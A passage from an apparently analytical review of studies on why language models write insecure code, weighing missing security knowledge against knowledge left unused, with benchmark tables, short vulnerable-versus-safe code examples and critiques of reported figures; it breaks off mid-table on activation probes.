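For the second layer, Patir and colleagues had the models write one program for each of the 119 tasks in CWEval and the 392 in BaxBench. They tried several interventions, including a generic reminder to write secure code and recursive criticism and improvement (RCI), in which a model criticises its own program and then rewrites it. They also ran Codex-Mini inside the Codex scaffold, which gives it files, a command line and a development environment. Each cell below gives the functional pass rate, the conditional security rate and the joint rate, in percent.

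| Model and method | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain request | 68.9 / 59.8 / 41.2 | 12.8 / 30.0 / 3.8 |
| with generic reminder | 68.1 / 63.0 / 42.9 | 12.2 / 41.7 / 5.1 |
| with RCI | 48.7 / 75.9 / 37.0 | 13.5 / 54.7 / 7.4 |
| SafeCoder | 65.5 / 61.5 / 40.3 | 17.1 / 49.3 / 8.4 |
| PurpCodeRL | 51.3 / 59.0 / 30.3 | 9.9 / 46.2 / 4.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, plain request | 84.9 / 71.3 / 60.5 | 52.6 / 65.0 / 34.2 |
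| with generic reminder | 82.4 / 87.8 / 72.3 | 53.8 / 71.1 / 38.3 |
| with RCI | 59.7 / 95.8 / 57.1 | 38.5 / 79.5 / 30.6 |
| in the Codex scaffold | 96.6 / 94.8 / 91.6 | 58.2 / 71.9 / 41.8 |

On CWEval, with a plain request, Codex-Mini wrote 72 programs that worked and resisted the attack, 29 that worked but were vulnerable, and 18 that didn't work. With the generic reminder, it wrote 86 that worked and resisted the attack, 12 that were vulnerable, and 21 that didn't work. In a task-by-task comparison, 20 programs began to pass the security test and 6 stopped passing it, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). The reminder contains little or nothing about the particular flaw, so most of the new defences must have come from the model. This is the study's best evidence for the elicitation explanation.

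The same reminder barely helped Qwen on CWEval, where the number of secure, working programs rose from 49 to 51. Yet Qwen's overall quiz score was 90.6%, less than two points below Codex-Mini's 92.3%. The quiz barely measured whatever allowed Codex-Mini to benefit from the reminder. Qwen may lack detailed knowledge that the quiz doesn't test, or it may be worse at turning a rule into working code.

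With RCI, only 3 of Codex-Mini's working programs were vulnerable, but the number of programs that didn't work rose from 18 to 48, and the number that were both secure and working fell from 72 to 68. Some failures came from applying too much security. One task required a program to run the command `ls -1`, which lists the files in a folder. Qwen's program read the folder directly instead of using the command line, which blocked the attack but failed the functional test. In an encryption task, the weakness was a predictable starting value, and Codex-Mini replaced the required AES-CBC mode with the more modern AES-GCM, so the benchmark could no longer decrypt the result. The substitution required some knowledge of encryption modes, but it didn't preserve what the user had asked for.

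Putting the relevant rule in the prompt had a similar trade-off. When Patir and colleagues did this, the conditional rate rose by 12.4 points, averaged over both benchmarks, but the joint rate fell by 1.1 points.

The results for the two security-trained models are harder to interpret. SafeCoder matched Qwen on CWEval. On BaxBench its joint rate was 8.4%, against Qwen's 3.8%, but an appendix lists SafeCoder's rate as 4.8%, which would leave almost no improvement. PurpCodeRL lost a lot of functionality on CWEval. The text describes it as behind Qwen on both benchmarks, but the published figures put it slightly ahead on BaxBench.

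The scaffold produced the best results, with 109 secure, working programs on CWEval and only 6 vulnerable ones. Patir and colleagues attribute this to better software construction, since the scaffold adds no security knowledge. Better construction explains why fewer programs were broken, but it doesn't fully explain why the share of working programs that were secure rose from 71% to 95%. An agent that runs and rereads its code also has more chances to notice a missing check, and the scaffold's own instructions may have contributed.

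### The headline gaps

Patir and colleagues subtract the joint rate from the quiz score and report an average gap of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. The CWEval figure doesn't match the nine rows of their results, which give an average gap of 38.6 points. The same calculation for BaxBench gives 71.8, close to the reported figure.

The bigger problem is that subtracting the programming score from the quiz score can produce a large gap even without any unused knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about security would get roughly 40% on the quiz by guessing and close to 0% on the programming tasks. The joint rate also counts every broken program as a failure to apply security knowledge. Qwen's gap on BaxBench is 87 points, but 87% of its applications didn't work. Using the conditional security rate removes this second problem.

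| | Quiz score minus joint rate | Quiz score minus conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CWEval | 49.4 | 30.8 |
| Codex-Mini, CWEval | 31.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen, BaxBench | 86.8 | 60.6 |
| Codex-Mini, BaxBench | 58.1 | 27.3 |
| Codex-Mini in scaffold, CWEval | 0.7 | −2.5 |

Across all nine rows, the average gap shrinks to about 17 points on CWEval and 35 on BaxBench. The conditional rate has its own weaknesses. RCI inflates it by breaking programs, and Qwen's 30% on BaxBench is based on only 50 working applications. Taken literally, the negative number in the last row would mean that Codex-Mini applies more security knowledge than it has, which is implausible and shows that the units have little in common.

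The quiz scores and the rates of insecure code are more informative when reported separately. Given a plain request, Qwen left 40% of its working CWEval programs open to attack and Codex-Mini left 29%, although both models answered about nine in ten quiz questions correctly. So knowing the rules well enough to pass a quiz isn't sufficient for writing secure code. This method can't measure how much of their security knowledge the models fail to use.

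### Four kinds of outcome

The third layer asks whether a program used the defence that the rules recommend. For each of 176 attacks, two language models listed the combinations of rules that would be enough to stop it. They then judged whether each working program followed every rule in at least one combination, with a further model call to settle disagreements. Comparing this verdict with the exploit test gives four outcomes. These are simplified Python versions of the study's examples:

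```python
# Principled success: follows the rules and stops the attack
db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?",
           (name, password))

# Secure by other means: stops the attack with a different defence
if not target.resolve().is_relative_to(folder.resolve()):
    raise ValueError("outside the folder")

# Compliant but vulnerable: follows the rules, attack still works
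if header in ALLOWED_HEADERS:
    value.encode("utf-8")          # error if not valid text
    response = header + ": " + value

# Actuation failure: no defence
page = "<p>" + comment + "</p>"
```

Principled success was the most common outcome. In one example, SafeCoder kept the user's name and password separate from the database query, so neither could change the query's meaning. In a second example, the Codex agent had to stop an attacker from reaching files outside a folder, so it checked where the final path pointed. The program was secure, but the judges marked it as not following the rules because they expected an allow-list or a particular way of standardising the path.

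In the third example, SafeCoder had to put a user-supplied value in an HTTP header. An attacker can insert extra headers by adding line breaks to such a value. SafeCoder did validate the value, but it only checked whether the value could be encoded as UTF-8, which line breaks can be. This implementation failure could come from missing knowledge or from knowledge not applied. SafeCoder had learned to validate but may not have learned what to check for.

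The last example repeats the `greet` problem. Patir and colleagues say it is not a knowledge gap because the model "can identify and explain output encoding". The model probably can, since escaping is one of the best-known rules in web security. But a quiz with fixed answers doesn't test whether a model can explain anything, and they support the claim with SafeCoder's general scores, not its answers about escaping. The program alone is consistent with either missing knowledge or knowledge that wasn't applied.

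These labels are rough. In 1,100 cases, the code was secure but didn't follow the listed rules, which suggests that the lists leave out many valid defences. In another 287, the code followed the rules but was still vulnerable. When a person labelled a sample of 100 programs, the automatic verdict agreed about 82% of the time, after adjusting for how common each outcome was. The categories are therefore more useful for finding examples than for counting how often models fail in each way.

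### Security knowledge or general ability

If security knowledge matters for writing secure code, models that know more should write safer programs. Patir and colleagues compared ten models and found a Spearman correlation between quiz score and joint rate of 0.71 on CWEval (p = 0.025) and 0.63 on BaxBench (p = 0.056). Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship.

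Much of the correlation comes from the three weakest models, CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and PurpCodeRL, which have the lowest quiz scores and the lowest joint rates on CWEval. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.14. The remaining seven models scored between 90.1% and 92.3% on the quiz, but their joint rates ranged from 40% to 61%. Two of the ten models are fine-tuned versions of a third, so the ten are not all independent.

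General ability would produce the same pattern. A more capable model interprets questions more accurately and writes better code, and its joint rate rises when more of its code works, even if that code is no more secure. Patir and colleagues report that the quiz score also predicts functional correctness, which knowledge of security rules would not easily explain.

Other studies suggest that general ability doesn't fully explain differences in how securely models write code. *SecureVibe* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.5 35B, run with the same agent software, on tasks where both wrote working code. Sol was more likely to identify the relevant security concern and to implement a control for it. Ordinary programming ability can't account for this difference, since both models completed the tasks, although Sol may still be stronger in ways these tasks don't measure. Lagonsin reports that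 in one of Ilya Kabanov's tests, the model that most often wrote correct code ranked last for security.

A better analysis would compare results for different rules within one model. If the model writes safer code for the rules it answers questions about correctly than for those it gets wrong, its general ability can't explain the difference, though the difficulty of the rules might. KAUGE has most of what this requires, because its questions and attacks are both linked to particular rules. The main obstacle would be the small number of wrong answers.

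### Defences that stay in the plan

Kabanov's Checkmarx-funded report, *Capability Without Security*, comes closer to linking a model's knowledge with a particular program. Kabanov is a research affiliate at MIT and formerly managed cloud AI safety and security at Google, according to IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps*.

The 200 tasks come from SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao, Wang and colleagues built from real open-source projects (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2026). In each task, an agent has to add a feature whose original implementation contained a vulnerability that developers later fixed. The agent gets a description of the feature but no security guidance. One of Kabanov's agents rebuilt a feature of Starlette, a Python web framework, and reintroduced a flaw that the maintainers had fixed in 2023.

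| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 24–36% working and secure |
| One-line security reminder | 1–8 points higher |
| Maximum reasoning effort (spot check) | No security gain, half as many working programs |
| Threat model before coding | 43–49% working and secure |
| Threat model and later security review | 47–56% working and secure |

A threat model is a written account of how someone might attack a program and what would stop them. In failures that Kabanov audited, agents named the exact defence they needed in their threat model and then left it out of the code. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* describes this as the pattern in the analysed failures, and Lagonsin writes of "several audited cases", but neither gives a count.

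Even a few such cases matter, because simple ignorance can't explain them. The agent recognised the risk and chose the defence without a hint about either. An agent might know the name of a defence without knowing how to build it in an unfamiliar project, but then poor attempts should be more common than no attempt at all. The gain from threat modelling also supports the elicitation explanation, because the models wrote the threat models themselves.

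Checkmarx's second argument is that the flaws and their fixes are public, so the models have very likely seen them in training. This argument is weaker because a model doesn't remember everything in its training data, and the fix for one framework's file handling may have appeared only a few times.

Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* page describes the 24% to 36% as a share of working code, whereas *Zombie CVEs* and Lagonsin treat it as a share of all answers. Checkmarx also says 65% to 75% of working programs were vulnerable. But if 36% of a model's answers were working and secure, and at most 95% worked, then at most 62% of the working ones were vulnerable, which is below that range. The sources also disagree about the extra steps, for which Checkmarx gives 2 to 2.5 times the tokens of coding alone and Lagonsin gives four to five times the computing cost.

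Checkmarx reports that the gap between working and secure code in Claude models widened from 38 to 63 percentage points in one generation. The gap can widen without the newer model being worse at security, because it equals the functional rate multiplied by the share of working programs that are vulnerable. If that share stays the same, the gap grows as more programs work. Checkmarx also acknowledges that in the SusVibes tasks the vulnerable version is the natural way to build the feature, so ordinary code should be secure more often.

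### When the question is a hint

A model can infer from a question about security that security matters, which is an important objection to all of these comparisons. KAUGE's question about the user profile gives much more help, because it mentions the missing permission check and offers a missing authorisation check as one of two possible answers. A person with no training in security could match the words. The CWEval descriptions never mention security. The quiz and the programming tasks therefore differ in how much help they give, as well as in whether a model has to recognise an answer or produce one.

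Supporters of the elicitation explanation can reply that the model needs a cue to use what it knows. This reply works if the cue is "consider security", but not if the cue contains the rule, because the model may then have learned the rule from the question. Asking for a threat model is a much weaker hint than a KAUGE question, which is one reason to give Kabanov's audited cases more weight than the quiz scores.

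The clearest evidence would be a model bringing up the risk when nobody has mentioned security. This can be checked in reasoning models because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected these traces from six open models on 97 CWEval tasks and 76 tasks from another benchmark, SecCodeBench, and searched them for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab".

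On CWEval, between 16.7% and 66.7% of the traces behind insecure programs contained a word about security, depending on the model. The highest figure, 12 of 18 programs, is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which writes very long traces. The other five models were at 26% or below. The percentages imply that 36 of the 131 insecure CWEval programs (27%) had a trace containing such a word, compared with about 40% of the secure programs. On SecCodeBench, the figures were 37% for insecure programs and 52% for secure ones.

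In most insecure cases the model never used these words, which fits missing knowledge or the model failing to recognize the risk better than it fits the model choosing to ignore a known risk. But the word search is crude and can err in both directions. The model may mention security in a trace only to say that something else will handle it, or it may discuss a dangerous input without using either word.

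Han and colleagues give an example of the latter. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, it noted unprompted that `#` and `?` would make the prefix invalid, but the check it wrote looked only for slashes and empty text. An attacker can submit `evil.com#`, and because everything after `#` is no longer part of the host name, the request goes to evil.com. The model reread its draft, judged the check sufficient and delivered it. It may have treated those characters as malformed input rather than as an attack, but its reasoning contained the fact it needed and its code did not use it.

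### Interrupting the draft

The model in that example wrote its draft well before it gave its answer, which is typical. Five of the six models had already written more than 73% of their final lines in the reasoning trace. SecReason, the system the paper is named after, intervenes between the draft and the final answer.

SecReason reads the model's reasoning trace as the model produces it and runs security rules on each completed statement. When a function or block of code ends, it runs other rules that follow data across several statements, for example from a user's input to a database query. If a rule matches, SecReason stops the model and inserts a short warning into its reasoning, and the model continues from there. The warning includes the name of the weakness, the suspicious code, a suggested fix and an instruction to keep the functionality. SecReason interrupts at most three times per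 rule.

Han and colleagues tested this with two models, on tasks where the model had written a vulnerable program at least once in five unassisted attempts. They also tried a generic instruction, telling the model that its code would run in production under strict security requirements and that it should reread its draft and fix any weaknesses. The table gives joint rates for the two benchmarks combined.

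| Help given | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 7% |
| Generic instruction to reread and fix | 62% | 59% |
| Interruption naming the flaw, no fix | 60% | 62% |
| Interruption naming the flaw and a fix | 81% | 88% |

The generic instruction raised the joint rate by about 50 points without naming a weakness or a defence. The first row looks somewhat worse than a fresh set of attempts would, because the tasks were chosen for having gone wrong, but most of them went wrong nearly every time, so the effect should be small. So for a large share of these programs, the models already had the knowledge to diagnose and repair the flaw. This is much stronger evidence for the elicitation explanation than a quiz score, because the models had to produce the defence in working code.

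Naming the flaw without a fix gave about the same joint rate as the generic instruction. It left fewer programs vulnerable but broke more of them. Adding the suggested fix raised the joint rate by another 20 points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma. Some of the programs that the fix helped probably needed information the model didn't have, as the knowledge explanation predicts, but a ready-made fix can also prevent mistakes in applying what the model knows.

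Under the generic instruction, too, some failures suggest missing knowledge and others suggest knowledge that wasn't applied. Han and colleagues read all 187 traces in which the model still delivered vulnerable code. In 72% of them, it had identified the potential vulnerability. Sometimes it declined to add a defence because the user hadn't requested one or because another part of the system should be responsible. In other cases it added an incomplete defence, such as a filter for private network addresses that still allowed redirects to them. In the remaining 28%, the model missed the flaw and considered unrelated risks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a written chain of thought may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so these categories are less certain than the test results.

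SecReason is less useful in practice than the last row suggests. An AI agent wrote SecReason's rules after seeing vulnerable programs for the same tasks. When Han and colleagues built rules from half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, the rules caught only 7% of the vulnerable programs. With standard rules from Semgrep, the joint rates were 28% and 23%. The suggested fixes may also suit these tasks unusually well, since the agent had seen vulnerable programs for them.

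A model that accepts any hint of a flaw will appear to know a lot about security if every program it sees is flawed. Han and colleagues therefore altered some rules to flag safe code. When the false warning arrived in the middle of the reasoning, the models explicitly rejected it in 45% of the cases examined, and in another 38% they accepted it but checked the suggested fix against their plan. When the same warning came as a new instruction after the program was finished, they accepted it 75% of the time. Their attempts to comply sometimes broke working code, and the share of programs failing functional tests rose by 5 to 11 percentage points.

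If a model agrees that a program is vulnerable, that is weak evidence of knowledge unless the researcher also asks it about safe programs. In the self-audit by Rahman and colleagues, each model reviewed both secure and insecure programs under the same instruction, which provided this control.

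## Where models' security knowledge is missing or wrong

Some of the programs that became secure only with SecReason's suggested fixes may have needed knowledge that the models didn't have. The missing-knowledge explanation is most convincing when a model wrongly answers a direct security question, or when reminding it to be careful doesn't help but giving it one fact helps a lot.

### Four things a model may not know

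There are at least four kinds of security knowledge. The most basic is knowing general rules, such as escaping a visitor's name before putting it on a web page. Another is knowing why a flaw is exploitable. A model that knows browsers interpret any HTML tag in the name can work out that deleting the word "script" won't stop an attack, which the rule alone doesn't explain.

Writing secure code also requires knowledge of how particular libraries and versions behave. Jinja, a Python library that fills in page templates, inserts text unescaped by default. Flask, a web framework that uses Jinja, turns escaping on for HTML templates, so the same template can be safe in a Flask program and open to attack in one that uses Jinja's defaults.

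Finally, some facts are missing because they are newer than the training data or private to an organisation, such as a vulnerability found in Jinja last week or a company's rule that every name must pass through its own cleaning function. The model never saw these facts in training, so no prompt can elicit them.

KAUGE's quiz covers general rules, and models did worst on why breaking its C and C++ rules is dangerous.

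### BASKET: a security course for models

In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) tested five models on tasks like those in a university course. Their framework, BASKET, follows Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort tasks into six levels, from remembering facts to creating something new.

At the lowest level, the models answered 266 multiple-choice questions. At the next three levels, they answered 68 questions from an introductory course. They also named the flaws in 100 vulnerable Python snippets, described how to attack the code and repaired it. They wrote threat models for 26 web applications, and at the top level they did five projects from a graduate course.

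| Level and scale | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember (% of web questions) | 84 | 73 | 83 | 81 | 74 |
| Understand (course, out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Apply (course, out of 5) | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Analyse (course, out of 5) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Evaluate (out of 100) | 93 | 81 | 69 | 67 | 49 |
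| Create (project average, out of 10) | 8.7 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

GPT-5-Mini ran at a temperature of 1 and the others at 0.2. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that performance drops sharply at the two highest levels, which fairly describes Llama (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion) but not GPT-5-Mini. They also calculate a "knowledge boundary", the highest level for which a model meets a minimum score at that level and every lower one. GPT-5-Mini's boundary was the top level for all three minimum scores they tried.

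The set-up may explain part of the difference. Every model except GPT-5-Mini had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which is tight for a threat model that has to describe a system and document at least five threats. The project marks are also noisy, because each comes from a single answer. On the static analysis project, Llama got 1 out of 10 at temperature 0.2 and 10 out of 10 at 0.8.

The prompt's wording also affected the scores. GPT-5-Mini averaged 4.9 out of 5 for naming the flaws in the snippets when told that there was one, and 4.1 when asked whether there was one, although its knowledge was the same both times. Every snippet was vulnerable, so the scores don't show how often it would have flagged safe code.

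The wrong answers are better evidence of missing knowledge than the average scores. Siddiq and colleagues found 51 recurring misconceptions in answers that scored 60% or less. Models invented an attack called "Distributed XSS", treated the hash function MD5 as encryption, and recommended HTTPS, which protects data in transit, as a defence against cross-site scripting. To stop users from opening each other's records, they suggested accepting only POST requests instead of checking permissions. The prompts asked directly about security, so a failure to think of security can't explain these errors.

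A few of the 51 errors are debatable. For example, the list counts treating division by zero as a security vulnerability as an error, but the CWE catalogue has an entry for it (CWE-369). The list also pools errors from all five models, and the weaker models probably contributed more of them.

### Telling a flaw from its fix

If a model knows why a flaw is exploitable, it should notice when the flaw is gone. Researchers check this with paired detection, in which they ask a model separately about a vulnerable function from a real project and the developers' fixed version. The model passes only if it flags the vulnerable version and does not flag the fixed one. A model that flags any code putting a visitor's name on a page would fail on `greet`, because it would flag both versions.

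The 2024 benchmark PrimeVul introduced the paired test. Its test set has 435 pairs, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text, according to *AEGIS* (2026). *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) reports that GPT-4 got only 12.9% of pairs right in 2024, even when it reasoned step by step.

They tested 68 models themselves, seven of them on six sets of pairs. Those seven, which include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, got between 6% and 25% of the pairs right, depending on the model and the set. These are some of the results on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, in percent:

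| Model | Both right | Flagged both | Cleared both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions, which would look impressive if it hadn't also flagged 84% of the fixed ones.

A model that flagged functions at random with probability *p* would get *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and the same share backwards, or 25% each if *p* is 0.5. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of backward pairs from the share of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 15.8 points on this measure, so it does respond to the fix, though not often. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scores 9.5. For 37 of the 68 models, the score was too small to distinguish from zero.

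*Can Open Large Language Models Catch Vulnerabilities?* (Lopes, Gasiba and colleagues) found the same tendency in Llama 3, Codestral and DeepSeek-R1. The three models flagged 83% to 97% of vulnerable snippets and 58% to 75% of safe ones. They picked the right CWE from a list of eight about 16% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Some of the categories overlap, so a wrong choice doesn't always mean the model misunderstood the flaw. A plausible explanation for the false alarms, from *ObliVul* (2026), is that many detection methods learn signs of danger, such as sensitive function calls, without checking whether the conditions for an attack still hold. The Mixture of Corrections study also found that models prompted to detect vulnerabilities performed close to chance.

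The test may exaggerate how little models know about why flaws are exploitable. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so nobody could judge them in isolation, and Cichoń and Dmitruk have no human score for comparison. A fixed function may also contain another flaw, in which case flagging it is correct. A classifier that used the internal activity of six of the models ranked the vulnerable and fixed versions far better than the models' own answers did, at least when the fix added code.

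The procedure a model follows also affects how well it judges code. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that first writes a specification of how the code should behave and then judges the code. It got 64% of PrimeVul's pairs right without extra training. Writing a specification first shouldn't have helped that much if the underlying model lacked knowledge of why the flaws were exploitable.

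*TREAT* (2025) reports a far higher figure, with GPT-4.1 judging both versions correctly in 90.8% of PrimeVul's pairs. That would mean judging at least 90.8% of the functions correctly, but the best model in TREAT's supposedly easier test on single functions scored only 69.5%, so it is hard to accept the figure as a result on the same test. GPT-4.1 may have seen the two versions together and only had to compare them, but that wouldn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions in 72.4% of pairs.

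### Old defaults and vulnerable versions

In Java, a developer can create an RSA cipher in either of these ways:

```java
Cipher.getInstance("RSA");
Cipher.getInstance("RSA/ECB/OAEPWithSHA-256AndMGF1Padding");
```

Java code can request an RSA cipher with a short name that leaves out the padding scheme or a long one that specifies OAEP, a safer scheme. Both versions encrypt and decrypt correctly, but with Java's usual provider, the short one defaults to an older padding scheme that has let attackers decrypt messages in some systems. A programmer who knows that RSA needs safe padding can still get this wrong by not knowing the library's default.

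Kharma, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code*, gave five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 200 tasks in each of four languages. They counted vulnerabilities with static analysis and reviewed the findings by hand.

| Language | Vulnerabilities in 1,000 programs | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 69 | RSA without OAEP (29) |
| Python | 40 | RSA without OAEP (18) |
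| C++ | 53 | Weak encryption or poor certificate checks (35) |
| C | 122 | Copying data without checking its size (66) |

The models often used old random number generation in Java, despite the improvements in Java 17, and commonly used outdated methods in C++. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites these results as evidence that models often default to outdated or insecure practices. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), which covers 4,442 Java tasks, gives outdated dependencies as a prime example of the risk.

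Kharma and colleagues examined only code, so these counts don't show that the models lacked the knowledge. The models may have known about OAEP and still written the more common line, as the toy model of pretraining predicts.

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating missing knowledge. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 Python tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each imported library. They looked up each version in a database of CVEs, which are public records of individual flaws in particular products. Depending on the model, the answers to 37% to 56% of the tasks included at least one version with a CVE.

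In a further experiment, the models were told to avoid versions with known CVEs or were given a list of suitable versions. The table gives the share of tasks with a vulnerable version.

| Model | No help | Instruction only | Versions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |

The instruction named the exact danger but had almost no effect, while supplying the missing facts removed most of the problem. This is what we would expect if missing knowledge were the cause.

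Wang and colleagues point out that 72% to 91% of the CVEs were public before each model's training cutoff, and infer that the models are, in principle, aware of the vulnerabilities. But, as with the public fixes that Checkmarx cites, the models may not remember them. A release number may appear in thousands of old projects but in far fewer records that link it to a flaw. The models were also unreliable about version numbers in general, and about 11% of the version strings matched no published release.

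Models probably also pick old versions out of habit. The typical version they picked came out 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff. A model could have avoided some of the CVEs by picking the newest release it knew of, even without knowing about particular flaws.

The headline rates overstate the harm. Every library in the test has had at least one CVE, and a program may never use the vulnerable part of a library. When a model gave no version, Wang and colleagues filled in the latest release as of February 2026. The most common vulnerable version in their results, Django 6.0.1, appears 400 times across the ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training cutoffs of nine of them, so the researchers must have filled in most of those 400 themselves.

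In a second condition, which serves as a baseline, the models listed their libraries in a separate file. GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of them, so nearly all the rest were the latest releases. Even so, 28% of its tasks had a known vulnerability. The figure was 46% when GPT-5.4 chose the versions itself, so about 18 points is a fairer estimate of the effect of those choices.

### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

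Frontier models also find vulnerabilities that human experts have missed, which is the best evidence against a general lack of security knowledge. Livshits writes that tools based on language models increasingly find previously unknown vulnerabilities, even in software that has already been heavily fuzzed (tested automatically with huge numbers of unusual inputs) or reviewed by expert human testers. He cites reports from Anthropic and from XBOW, a startup that builds such tools.

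To find an unknown flaw, a model has to work out how an attacker's input could reach a weak point and what would happen there, because there is no description of the flaw to recall. A system that does this in well-tested software has working knowledge of why at least some flaws are exploitable, so the model inside it very likely has the more basic knowledge that web pages should escape visitors' names.

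But a model hunting for bugs works under much easier conditions than one writing code. Someone has told it to look for flaws. It can run the program, inspect a crash and revise its idea, so it gets some of what it needs from its tools. It can also try many times. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 98%. A model writing an application, however, has to handle every risky place correctly. If it handles each of 100 such places correctly 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 13%.

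This difference also helps reconcile the discoveries with the paired tests. A model that flags most functions, including the fixed ones, is nearly useless as a judge. A bug-hunting agent can still be useful despite many false alarms, because it can test each suspicion by trying to build an attack, and only the attacks that work count as discoveries. Reports of successful finds also give little information about how many flaws the same agents missed.

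These discoveries show that strong models can produce and use detailed security knowledge when they have a clear aim and a way to check their ideas. They don't show that models recall this knowledge during an ordinary coding request, and they are no evidence that a model knows which releases of a library are safe.

### What larger models still lack

Gaps in knowledge of general security rules seem to occur mainly in small and older models. In BASKET, the large drops on threat models and projects were mostly in the two smallest models, and the RSA results come from models released in 2024. A current frontier model that leaves out a well-known defence has probably still learned the rule.

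Larger models have less of an advantage at judging whether a flaw is still exploitable. Averaged over Cichoń and Dmitruk's six sets of pairs, the share of pairs answered correctly minus the share answered backward was 11.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 9.0 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5.2. Models are still weak at this when they give a single verdict on an isolated function, but the discoveries in real software suggest that tools and repeated attempts overcome much of the weakness.

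Models' knowledge of library versions doesn't clearly improve with size or newer training data. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent training cutoff in Wang and colleagues' study, January 2026, but half of the versions it named dated from June 2023 or earlier. It named a vulnerable version in about half of the tasks, similar to most of the other models.

Facts newer than the training data will remain a problem for any model, however capable. Across the ten models, about 18% of the CVEs became public only after the model's cutoff. A company's private rules never enter the training data. Someone has to supply both kinds of information when the model writes the code, for instance through retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

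## Whether a network's activations distinguish safe from unsafe code

When a model flags both a vulnerable function and its fixed version as vulnerable, its activations still differ because the two texts differ. If the activations separate safe code from unsafe code when the model's answers don't, the network contains information that the model doesn't report. That would support the elicitation explanation, but how strongly depends on what the activations represent and whether the model uses them.

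### Layers, activations and probes

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adjusts the vector using the vectors of earlier tokens, and the numbers it produces are its activations. In later layers, the vector for `name` in `greet` may reflect that `name` is an argument and that the function joins it to HTML. The last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token.

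The numbers have no labels, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to read a property from them. They run functions already known to be vulnerable or safe through the model, record the activations at one layer, and combine each function's token vectors into a single vector *h*, for instance by averaging. The most common probe is logistic regression:

*p*(vulnerable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

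The term *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, until vulnerable functions tend to get high probabilities and safe ones low probabilities.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. The first tends to be high when outside text reaches the output, and the second when the code transforms that text. With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −1, a probe would give these results:

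| Function | Activations | *w*·*h* + *b* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `greet` without escaping | (3, 1) | 1 | 73% |
| `greet` with escaping | (3, 4) | −2 | 12% |
| Returns a fixed heading | (0, 0) | −1 | 27% |

On a graph of the two activations, the probe corresponds to a straight line that separates the unsafe function from the safe ones. Neither activation would be enough alone, because the first is the same for both versions of `greet`, and no cut-off on the second separates the unsafe function's 1 from the safe functions' 0 and 4. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

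### Probes compared with the models' own answers

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained a linear probe for each of five open models on vulnerable and fixed versions of Python functions. The vulnerabilities were path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder), command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each of which developers had fixed by changing one function. A probe succeeded if it scored the vulnerable version higher than the fix. Guessing would succeed half the time.

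Wiryadi also asked each model whether the function was vulnerable and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The table shows how often each method ranked the vulnerable version higher, in percent.

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Devstral-Small | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 63.4 | 66.9 | 60.8 | 66.2 | 61.2 |
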